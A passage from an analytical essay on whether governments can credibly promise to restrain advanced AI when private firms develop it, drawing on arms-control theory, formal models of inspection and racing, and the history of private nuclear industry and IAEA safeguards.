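# Credible international commitments when a technology is developed by private firms

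## What makes a promise between states credible, and where private firms come in

In the study of international relations, a credible commitment is a promise that others believe the promiser will be able and willing to keep when the time comes. States have promised restraint with many dangerous technologies, for example by agreeing to stop testing a weapon or to limit the size of an arsenal. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem of credibility, but private companies design, own and sell it, so a government that promises restraint is mostly making a promise about what its companies will do.

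A commitment is a pledge to do something later, or to refrain from doing it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI, and they call a pledge credible when those rivals believe it. This definition doesn't require the government to be sincere, and sincerity alone doesn't make its pledge credible.

Within a country, courts do much to make contracts credible, because a judge can force a party that breaks one to pay damages. States have no such judge above them. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, points out that the founders of the United Nations gave its court and its assembly little power of their own. Nobody could force a state to honour a treaty, so other states could not be certain that it would.

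Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, fills part of the gap. It doesn't punish cheating, but it lets the other side know when to stop keeping its own half of the bargain. A promise needs verification if a party would gain by secretly breaking it, but not if keeping it is plainly in that party's interest.

A state can make a sincere promise and still not be believed, because it decides later whether to keep its word, and its situation may have changed by then. Suppose a state would lose 10 units of value in trade and reputation by breaking a promise. If it would gain only 3 from the breach, it does better to comply. If a technical breakthrough raises the gain to 50, it does better to break the promise, even though it would still lose 10. A rival that expects the breakthrough will discount the promise from the start.

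Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They think AI could make it severe, since a country with a large enough lead might no longer fear the retaliation that normally deters a breach. They also describe a type shift problem. Officials leave, and the ones who stay change their minds, so even perfect knowledge of what a government wants now is a poor guide to what it will want once it is far stronger. Their hardest case is an extreme one in which the United States could threaten any rival's survival at will, and they say it is not at all clear that AI will ever confer such an advantage. A rival that is unsure whether the United States will gain this advantage needs less reassurance than one that is certain it will.

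### Tying hands and paying in advance

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make others believe it. Leaders can tie their hands, by ensuring that they will suffer later if they break their word, or sink costs, by spending money up front that they will not get back whatever they do next.

The American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War is the usual example of tied hands. It was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, but Reiter, who traces the reasoning to the economist Thomas Schelling, explains that the soldiers' deaths would have forced a wider American intervention, and that Moscow knew this. Fearon's example of sunk costs is mobilising troops, which costs money even if no war follows. An observer may infer that a government indifferent to the quarrel would not have spent that money. The political scientist Slantchev argues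 that military moves both sink costs and tie hands, because an army already in the field has cost money and has also made fighting a more attractive option. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, finds both mechanisms in international bodies, which can bind their members or serve them as costly signals.

Both examples concern a willingness to fight. A promise to hold back is harder to support with a sacrifice made in advance, and Patell and Guest show why. Suppose two governments each have a growing technological lead, and one would hold back while the other means to exploit its lead when it can. Both want their rivals to stay calm in the meantime, but the aggressive government wants this more because it has more to gain from being left undisturbed. It will therefore make any sacrifice the restrained one would make, so a rival can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of government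 it faces.

Tying hands works better here because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its word. But the penalty must exceed the gain from the breach, and someone must be able to impose it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the breach seemed to help the United States. Reiter concludes from his study of Cold War crises that states hardly ever tie their hands, because they want to keep a way out of the wrong war. His cases are promises to fight, while the danger in promising not to build something is falling behind, but states seem likely to want a way out just as much.

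### The state's hold over its firms

All of this treats the state as a single actor that can do whatever it decides to do. When private firms hold the technology, a rival must believe both that the government will want to keep its promise and that it can make its firms comply. Suppose the rival puts the chance that the government will want to comply at 80 percent, and the chance that a willing government could make its firms comply at 60 percent. It should then expect compliance only 48 percent of the time. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a rival may be unable to rely on a government even when it trusts that government's intentions.

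Diplomatic texts already distinguish between what states agree to and what they ask of companies. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites a document in which states adopted the norm that technologies should comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights principles.

The standard account of the second link comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), who described international negotiation as a game at two tables. A government negotiates with its foreign counterparts at one table and, at the other, with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home whose consent or cooperation it needs. A deal has to be acceptable at both. Putnam therefore distinguished two ways of breaking a deal. Voluntary defection is the cheating familiar from game theory, in which a government could keep its promise but expects to gain more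 by breaking it. Involuntary defection is a breach by a government that wanted to comply but could not make domestic actors do so. In one of Putnam's cases, American negotiators agreed in the Kennedy Round of trade talks to abolish a customs rule, the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to ratify the change.

Putnam's idea of ratification is broad enough to include companies, even though they do not vote on treaties. It covers any domestic process needed to endorse or carry out an agreement. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund but labour unions withhold the cooperation it requires, ratification in Putnam's sense has failed, even if parliament approved the programme. An AI company could cause ratification to fail in much the same way by ignoring an agreed limit or moving its work abroad to escape one.

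Fear of involuntary defection can prevent a deal as surely as fear of cheating. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, a major issue was whether President Carter could deliver what he promised on energy policy, and he told the press afterwards that "each of us has been careful not to promise more than he can deliver". His negotiators had told the other governments that domestic politics severely limited what he could promise, but also that he could deliver whatever he did promise. The tension between those arguments recurs wherever a government faces strong domestic interests. Weakness at home helps a negotiator bargain, since he can say that he would gladly concede more if his own side would accept it, but it also makes his promises less credible.

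Putnam also warns that a government may pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. A government that privately wanted its AI companies to race ahead could publicly regret failing to stop them, and a foreign observer would have trouble proving that the regret was insincere. Putnam thinks concern for reputation restrains this somewhat, though he leaves open how far a country's reputation carries over to its negotiators, or theirs to the country. In his account, a negotiator who has shown that he can deliver at home finds it easier to strike deals abroad.

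Foreign governments may not believe that a company is separate from its state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. The analysts consistently treated the laboratory's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way will see a company's breach as a breach by its state, and will give little weight to the state's claim that it could not prevent it.

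### Who develops advanced AI

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), led by OpenAI (19), Google (12) and the Chinese firm Alibaba (11). The report credits 50 models to the United States and 30 to China; its web edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35. "Notable" is a loose category that includes models for their citations or historical interest. Fewer companies are frontier developers, meaning those that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the United States these include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put them six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. For China, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* names the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent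 and ByteDance and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese companies release their best systems as open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can copy and run them.

A government that owns a weapons programme can end it by ordering its own staff to stop, whereas a government that wants to stop an AI company must use laws, contracts or pressure on people who answer to investors. AI companies choose what to train and when to release it, and look for customers afterwards. Private manufacture alone does not explain the difference, because defence contractors build most American military systems, as Patell and Guest note, but they build them to government order.

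### What the evidence has to settle

The credibility of such a promise depends first on whether the state wants to restrain its firms. The American debate shows that this wish can be conditional. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. The companies also influence what the state wants. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that they will lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation, and gain political and economic power.

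Sources disagree about whether export controls on advanced chips show that Washington can restrain private firms. *Architecture Without an Architect?* cites the controls as evidence of the state's strength, because they limit who can obtain compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, treat them as a sign of weakness because, by their account, the chipmaker Nvidia repeatedly found ways around them. A government may also have to rely on firms to learn what it should restrain, since insight into the strengths and weaknesses of new models is held mainly by the laboratories that build them, as Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power*.

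Credibility also depends on whether outsiders can see what the state has done. Patell and Guest say that to trust a promise to forgo a dangerous capability, a rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about lack the capability and that no others exist. Finding hidden systems may require tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country. Public information will provide little evidence on either point. Stanford HAI found, for example, that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Inspectors could ask for more than companies publish, but they would be asking for trade secrets. Poor visibility also brings back Putnam's problem, because a rival that sees only that a company has broken the terms cannot tell whether the government was unwilling or unable to stop it.

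People can reach three different conclusions about these questions. The first is that private development weakens commitments, and Klyman and Piliero come closest to arguing this. They point out that nuclear weapons needed materials that few states could make and that intelligence agencies could monitor, while AI is spread across tens of firms and governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how. High investment also gives everyone involved a reason to look for loopholes. Their main concern is the spread of AI, which is a slightly different matter from the credibility of a promise. They still see some hope for agreement, since they think the United States and China together have enough of the world's computing power to decide what controls to place on advanced systems.

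There is also a decent case that private development makes a state's promises more credible. A government that runs its own laboratory can reverse its policy with a confidential order. To restrain companies, it often has to pass a law or issue a licence publicly, and it must act publicly again to release them, which makes the policy harder to reverse. Outsiders can also learn of violations from companies' accounts, from employees who quit and talk, and from competitors, which have good reason to report a rival that breaks a costly rule they obey. On the pessimistic view, competition drives firms to evade limits, but on this view it would also help expose evasion. The argument is more persuasive for countries with independent courts and newspapers.

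Or ownership may hardly matter. A government that badly wants to control a company can use the law, its purchasing power and, as a last resort, force. A government that does not want to can cheat just as well with its own laboratory, and Reiter's findings suggest that governments guard their freedom to do so. However, lobbying partly shapes what a government wants, so private ownership may weaken commitments before any question of control arises. The view can still be tested. If it is right, state-run programmes should have produced about as many broken promises as private ones where governments wanted restraint equally. If private development weakens commitments, the record should instead contain companies that broke limits their governments were seriously trying to enforce. If private development helps, employees, competitors or company records should have revealed some breaches that a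 state laboratory would have kept secret.

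## What theory and formal models predict

A formal model reduces a problem to a few actors, the choices open to each, and a number for how much each actor values every outcome. The modeller then works out what the actors would do if each followed its own interest and expected the others to do the same. This can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, or that a plausible argument fails, but not that the assumptions are true. Most models of arms control contain two states and no companies, so they don't directly show what private ownership changes.

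### Inspections that reveal too much

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2 percent of its output. Two rivals that can foresee how an arms race will end could save the money by agreeing on that outcome now. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do this because letting a rival check for cheating may also let it see too much. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side look.

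In their model one state may build a new weapon and the other watches it. In each round the watching state either offers a settlement of their disputes or does something costly, such as going to war or building up its own forces. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It can then pay a cost, k, for a chance, λ, of obtaining the weapon in that round. The watching state detects such an attempt with probability τ, which is higher if it has inspectors on the ground. Under a deal, the arming state receives a reward for not trying and loses it if the other side finds out that it tried. Leaving aside the discount on future rounds, a deal without inspectors can hold when

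(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, and also the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is the weapon's value to the arming state, compared with what that state would get if caught. The left side is the reward the arming state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose an attempt costs 1 unit and succeeds 10 percent of the time, and the deal saves 20. If the weapon is worth 60, the deal holds as long as the watching state would detect at least about 17 percent of attempts. If the weapon is worth 160, the state would have to detect 72 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the transparency requirement.

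Spies and satellites can sometimes detect enough cheating to sustain an arms deal. If they can't, the arming state has to admit inspectors, who also learn about the base around the weapon they came to look for. The security requirement limits how revealing inspections can be, because if the watching state learns enough, it will do better by attacking or out-building its rival than by honouring the deal. Suppose it reaches that point once inspections catch half of all attempts to cheat. The two states can then settle on any detection rate between 17 and 50 percent if the weapon is worth 60, but no rate will satisfy both if it is worth 160.

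If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The obstacle is therefore the other information that inspections would reveal. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

Iraq after the Gulf War shows that a government may obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, whose access could have endangered Saddam Hussein. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the programmes, also guarded him, and he lived in the palaces big enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials took the obstruction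 as proof that he had weapons to hide. A company that turned inspectors away to protect its trade secrets could easily cause the same misunderstanding.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them, but failed to limit air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and American negotiators ruled out direct limits because nobody could verify where civilian industry ended and military use began. Inspectors might have told the difference, as they had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, but Britain feared they would also discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

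Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the races come from only three historical settings, which is a small sample. They argue that domestic politics, which earlier writers considered the main obstacle to arms control, causes trouble only because the hawks on each side demand inspections that the other side can't safely accept. This explanation seems incomplete for companies, since a company may oppose a limit to protect its profits even if the inspections would be harmless.

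The best theoretical support for the optimistic view of private development is that private ownership could make strict monitoring easier for a country to accept. Coe and Vaynman compare two countries. In the first, the press is free and civilian firms with no security role own the relevant sites. In the second, the military runs the sites and the government conceals much of what it does. Inspectors would learn few secrets of military value in the first country, so it could accept stricter monitoring than the second.

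It is less certain how far the model applies to frontier developers. Patell and Guest note that the US military has awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so an inspector at one of these companies might come across military work. The model also has a single decision-maker that chooses both whether to arm and whether to admit inspectors. With private development, the government admits the inspectors, but the company does the research and loses the trade secrets. The model's security requirement counts only military harm, so companies could fight a deal that satisfies it.

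Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model but remark that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state may then be punished even while it is complying. A company training a large AI model for ordinary customers might set off many false alarms.

### Which technologies resist control

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology "dual-use" explains little. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) divides the concept into distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast an owner could convert it. When distinguishability is low, a rival needs more monitoring to be sure of catching a violation. Integration is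 how deeply a technology is embedded in the military and in the civilian economy. It depends on the technology's range of uses and on how cheap each additional unit is. When integration is high, each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons, and graded each one high or low on both attributes. They supported the grades with a codebook and case studies. Because a few technologies changed grade over time, there are 29 cases.

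| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. The technology itself puts up few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors may go. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". |

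The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and it has serious verification problems. The pattern is suggestive, but the dead zone contains just five cases, and because each attribute has only two grades, one debatable judgement can move a technology into a different category.

Space technology moved into the dead zone as it developed. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs and didn't look like weapons, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit with no provision for verification. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Commercial satellite services were ending the governments' monopoly, and by the 1980s shipping companies and surveyors relied on them. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked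 to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans couldn't find a way to prove that it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose too much about both military and civilian systems. Commercial growth was part of the reason for the move, though the armed forces were also finding more uses for satellites in those years.

The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of long-range missiles in 1964 but did limit them in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think a change in how the Soviet Union based its rockets mattered more, because it had begun to put missiles in underground silos and launch spacecraft from separate, well-known sites. Vaynman co-wrote both papers, which use the same case as evidence for different mechanisms. Both explanations could be right, but there are too few historical cases to determine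 how much weight to give each.

The rocket case also shows that governments can make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart by how they deploy it. A government could run its military AI in dedicated facilities and leave commercial data centres to civilian work. Buying military AI from companies that also serve civilian customers makes the two uses harder to tell apart.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect that the obstacles to controlling it will be insurmountable. Any sign that a system is military would be hidden in its code, and states would hesitate to let a rival examine code that might reveal the workings of many other systems. They instead recommend rules about behaviour, such as what a state may do with AI, because others can observe the effects. But others can respond only after the damage is done.

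This forecast extrapolates beyond the data set, which leaves out technologies that serve only as components of weapons or that merely improve them, such as microprocessors and electricity. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology. They also say that states had little to gain from limiting the excluded technologies, so we can infer little from the lack of treaties on them about whether a treaty was possible.

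Private development tends to make both problems worse. Vaynman and Volpe observe that technologies with commercial origins are usually cheaper, because competition drives costs down, and that cheap technologies spread into more uses. Inspections could then expose more trade secrets. But inspectors need to tell military from civilian AI only if an agreement treats them differently. A cap on every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, would make the distinction unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar idea for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and checked compliance without inspectors. They would have lost the whole civilian value of motor vehicles. Much of the cost of a general cap on AI training would likewise fall on private companies and their customers.

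### How competition wears down caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models AI development as a race in which teams can trade safety for speed. A much simpler game with invented numbers can show why the number of teams matters and how information can affect the outcome.

Suppose two equally skilled laboratories each choose to be careful or to rush. A laboratory that rushes will beat a careful one, but if a rushed system wins, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everybody. Winning safely is worth 1, seeing the rival win safely is worth 0.5, and a disaster is worth 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.75. A laboratory that rushes while the other is careful can expect only 0.7, so neither has a reason to break an agreement to be careful if it believes the other will keep it. But a laboratory that thinks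 its rival will rush can expect 0.525 if it rushes too and only 0.35 if it is careful.

With a third laboratory, rushing becomes the better choice even for a laboratory that trusts the other two completely. If all three are careful, each has a one in three chance of winning and can expect only 0.67, while rushing alone still yields 0.7. All three therefore rush, and each ends up with 0.47. A promise that both believed was enough for two laboratories, but three also need a penalty for rushing. Greater hostility has the same effect as adding a laboratory. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, even two laboratories will race.

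Information about who is ahead can make developers more likely to rush, so a scheme that published every company's progress could provoke the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Suppose the two original laboratories learn that one of them is ahead and will win if both are careful. The one behind now expects 0.5 from being careful and 0.7 from rushing, so it rushes, and the leader has to rush too to stay ahead. Neither would have rushed while both were unsure who was ahead.

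The game has no government in it. If one were added, with all the laboratories in its country and no preference about which of them wins, it would want them all to be careful. It would have good reason to punish the ones that rush, even without a treaty. If there are also laboratories abroad, every restriction at home improves a foreign laboratory's chance of winning. A government that is serious about safety may therefore enforce it only if it believes that the other government is doing the same.

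Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that models of this type are static. They class Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model among those with a finite endpoint that the players know in advance. In a contest that goes on for many rounds, a player can respond to cheating by ending its own cooperation, so knowing what a rival has done helps sustain cooperation. It therefore seems that information can start a race when it shows who is ahead but deter one when it shows who has cheated.

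### Paying a rival to stay behind

Stafford and Trager's own model, published as a preliminary draft, has two states, a leader and a laggard. In each round, a state may pay for research, which sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings an ordinary benefit, which is largest while the other state has not matched it. At a point neither state can foresee, a discovery produces "transformative AI", which benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other in every later round.

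If the players ignore each other's past behaviour, they race, although a laggard that falls far enough behind may drop out. If they take it into account, a pact is also possible. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant, and in return the laggard does no research. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing permanently. The leader gains because it is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gains technology without paying to develop it. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one of them is experimenting.

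The pact may hold only if the gap is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research produces a discovery 40 percent of the time, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The pact works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race because it has a fair chance of winning. If the leader is three or more ahead, it would rather keep its discoveries because it has little fear of being overtaken. Higher stakes can help the pact hold. When Stafford and Trager cut the cost of losing from 4 to 1, the pact failed at every gap because the leader no longer had enough to fear.

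In the model, whether a state that is far behind keeps racing depends on how valuable ordinary AI is before the breakthrough arrives. It gives up if the everyday benefits are small, but if they are large enough, the states race however wide the gap between them. Private ownership may matter here, though the model doesn't cover it. Each state in the model suffers from every accident, whoever causes it, whereas a company keeps the profit from a new system while much of the harm from an accident falls on other people. Compared with the risk, the benefit therefore looks larger to the company than to its government, so companies might keep racing in conditions where their governments would have stopped.

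The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out. Stafford and Trager find conditions in which only payment works, conditions in which only sharing technology works, and others in which either works. Payment can fail because the gap then grows with every discovery, until the leader may be so far ahead that it has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can anticipate this and will start to race before that point, so the leader stops paying even earlier, and the deal can unravel from the beginning. Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat.

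Stafford and Trager also tried versions of the model with poor monitoring. In one, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader learns of it only if there is an accident or the laggard openly uses its findings. The pact still held for some parameter values, for instance when the breakthrough was likely to be far off or accidents would do great damage. This counters the claim that nothing can work without perfect verification, but the result is modest because it holds only for some values and nobody has measured the real ones.

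Stafford and Trager's historical case is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a plain ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that could have built one within a decade, and the superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could make nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that another scholar, Swango, denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade, and that some studies found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek a bomb. The case is consistent with the model but does not prove it, because alliances and security guarantees also kept countries from building a bomb.

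The pact restrains only the laggard. The leader continues towards transformative AI and the laggard accepts that it will lose, so this result doesn't help a government that wants both sides to stop.

Stafford and Trager allow for private research by assuming that a state has better access than its rival to its own firms' technology, through export controls or informal pressure. Sharing a discovery requires more than better access, because a US government that had promised to hand one over would first have to obtain it from a company that might have spent billions on it. Companies could also destroy the bargain by releasing leading models or selling the use of them, since a laggard would then get part of its reward without giving up research. And because any breach sends both sides back to racing, one company that hid a discovery in the leading country, or did forbidden research in the lagging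 one, could end the pact against the wishes of both governments, which Putnam would call involuntary defection.

It would also be hard to tell whether the gap was the right size. Dan Wang's estimate of the American lead is in months, which can't be converted into the model's units. Each country also has several companies, so the gap depends on which ones are compared.

### Promises that must outlast a shift in power

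The pact depends on a laggard that can still catch up. Patell and Guest consider the harder case in which it can't, because powerful AI has put the leader too far ahead. A promise made today may not bind a state that has become far stronger, and this power shift problem undermines most of the usual penalties. A sum that looks ruinous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Spreading the payments over many years doesn't help either, since an aggressive government would make them too.

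Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the government gets back only if it behaves well. The United States could, for example, keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But they caution that the deposit would have to be very large, that it is unclear when the United States should get it back, and that a country with powerful AI might take it by force. They regard the idea as speculative and far outside normal policy. If private firms develop the AI, the government would also have to buy the chips or order companies to move their own.

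Another proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer's AI should behave. Private companies write these documents and can change them, so a foreign government would need assurance that the law prevented them from doing so secretly. It would also need to know that the models followed the specifications, which no developer can yet guarantee.

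The type shift problem, that a government's aims may change after it makes a promise, also applies to companies. Boards dismiss chief executives and investors sell their shares, so a rival that has come to trust one management may soon be dealing with another. But according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty that comes with new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. This suggests that instability doesn't always make agreements less likely, though the claim concerns whether states sign them, not whether they keep them.

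Patell and Guest anticipate the objection that they write about governments while companies are building the AI. They answer that the government can buy dangerous capabilities from independent companies, that it may become more closely involved with them in future, and that foreign governments may assume close ties even where few exist. These are good answers for the promise Patell and Guest have in mind, which is not to use AI to threaten another country's survival. An army would have to carry out that threat, and a government can restrain its own soldiers without controlling any company. The answers don't carry over to a promise that nobody in the country will build a certain kind of system, because the government would have to control every company to keep that promise.

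### When firms comply and when states enforce

Neither Coe and Vaynman's model nor Stafford and Trager's includes firms that might disobey the state, and the small game in which laboratories rush has no state. A model of promises about private technology needs both. In a simple version, a firm complies if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds its gain from cheating, and a state enforces the agreement if it values the agreement more than the lead it gives up.

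Suppose a firm has a turnover of $50 billion, and its country fines firms 3 percent of turnover for breaking an agreed limit, which here is $1.5 billion. If the regulator detects one violation in five, the firm can expect to lose $0.3 billion by cheating, so the fine deters only violations worth less than that. If secretly training a forbidden model would bring in $2 billion, the fine would not deter the firm even if detection were certain. With one violation in five detected, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, a fifth of the firm's turnover, unless the state could threaten something worse, such as closing the firm down.

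The state might value the agreement at $40 billion a year, mostly because its rival is also holding back, and the lead it gives up at $25 billion, so it enforces the agreement. If a breakthrough raises the value of the lead to $60 billion, the state would rather not enforce it, and it can weaken enforcement without withdrawing from the agreement or changing the law. If it employs fewer inspectors and the chance of detection falls from 20 percent to, say, 5 percent, the fine deters only gains below $75 million. A foreign government can read the size of the fine in the statute book, but the chance of detection, which shows whether the state still intends to keep its promise, is much harder to observe.

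The number of firms also matters. If five firms each comply with probability 0.95, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. With ten firms it is about 0.60. A rival that needs all of them to comply therefore has less reason for confidence than any single firm's record would suggest.

But the firms' decisions are not independent. The same regulator watches all five, so if it loses interest, they all learn that cheating has become safer. They also watch one another. Suppose cheating would earn a firm $0.25 billion if its competitors comply, but $0.4 billion once one of them has cheated, because it would also win back lost customers. If the expected penalty is $0.3 billion, no firm has an incentive to cheat first, but one breach would give all the others a reason to follow. If the five always acted together, the chance of full compliance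 would be 0.95, higher than the 0.77 for independent decisions, but in the other 5 percent of cases the whole agreement would collapse, rather than suffer a single violation that the state could punish.

Competition might also prevent the first breach. If firms reported one another, and this raised the chance of detection from 20 to 50 percent, the expected penalty would rise to $0.75 billion, enough to deter a firm even after a competitor has cheated. Whether rivalry spreads violations or exposes them depends on how much a firm gains by cheating and how likely its competitors are to notice and report it. Both have to be estimated from the record of real agreements and companies.

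## How far nuclear programmes were run by states

Governments owned the nuclear bombs, but private companies operated many of the plants that made the bombs' ingredients and came to own much of the civilian nuclear industry. International inspectors spend most of their time on that civilian industry, so the closest nuclear counterpart to an AI company is a privately owned reactor or fuel plant. People who expect AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons often contrast government-owned nuclear technology with company-owned AI, which is accurate for the bombs but not for much of the civilian industry.

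### From government monopoly to private industry

In 1946 Congress transferred the Manhattan Project, the US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs, to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", which in practice meant the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The government owned all such material in the country, including any produced later. *Nuclear Power*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes the arrangement as a government monopoly over both military and civilian uses.

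The government still needed companies to run its plants. During the war, DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. General Electric later ran Hanford, and Monsanto ran the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the National Academies. Union Carbide produced enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, and Dow Chemical made weapon parts near Denver. The National Archives' catalogue entry for the Oak Ridge contract files, *RG 326*, lists more than a dozen companies.

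These companies had little say in what they made. The government owned the buildings and the material, decided how much to produce and was the only customer. In January 1964 President Johnson announced that the United States would shut down four plutonium reactors and cut its production of enriched uranium by a quarter. General Electric ran three of the reactors and DuPont ran the fourth. Neither company could have continued production without the government, whereas an AI company might be able to continue its work.

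The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* recounts that by the early 1950s critics of the 1946 Act complained that it shut out private enterprise, concentrated too much on military uses and created needless secrecy. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors and use fissile material, but section 52 kept all of the material in government ownership, and companies leased their fuel. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964 and made it compulsory for power reactors from mid-1973. The enrichment plants stayed in government hands until the 1990s.

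For ten years, American companies could own a reactor but not the fuel inside it. The government could have enforced a promise about a private reactor by taking back the fuel. It has no such leverage over frontier AI developers, though it could create some by buying the most advanced chips and leasing them to those developers.

The US government did not always know where the nuclear material it owned was. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that NUMEC, a private company that processed government uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. Investigators have never settled whether the plant lost it as waste or somebody diverted it to Israel.

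Other countries divided the work between the state and private companies differently. Canada's reactor exporter was a state corporation, West Germany's belonged to the private companies Siemens and AEG, and private utilities own most of Japan's reactors. This variety makes the nuclear record more useful for judging private ownership than the American weapons programme alone.

### How inspectors reach a private plant

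Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Safeguards agreements follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Only the state and the agency sign the agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on the state's territory or under its control anywhere, whoever owns it. A company that runs a plant answers to its own government, which must make it cooperate.

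The state first sets up a national accounting system. It divides each plant into "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. Before a new plant receives nuclear material, the state tells the agency the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, and the route the material will take. Inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the description.

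Once the plant is running, the operator records every change in its stock, and the state sends the agency a report within 30 days of the end of the month. The operator also counts the physical stock from time to time. The difference between the recorded and counted amounts is called "material unaccounted for".

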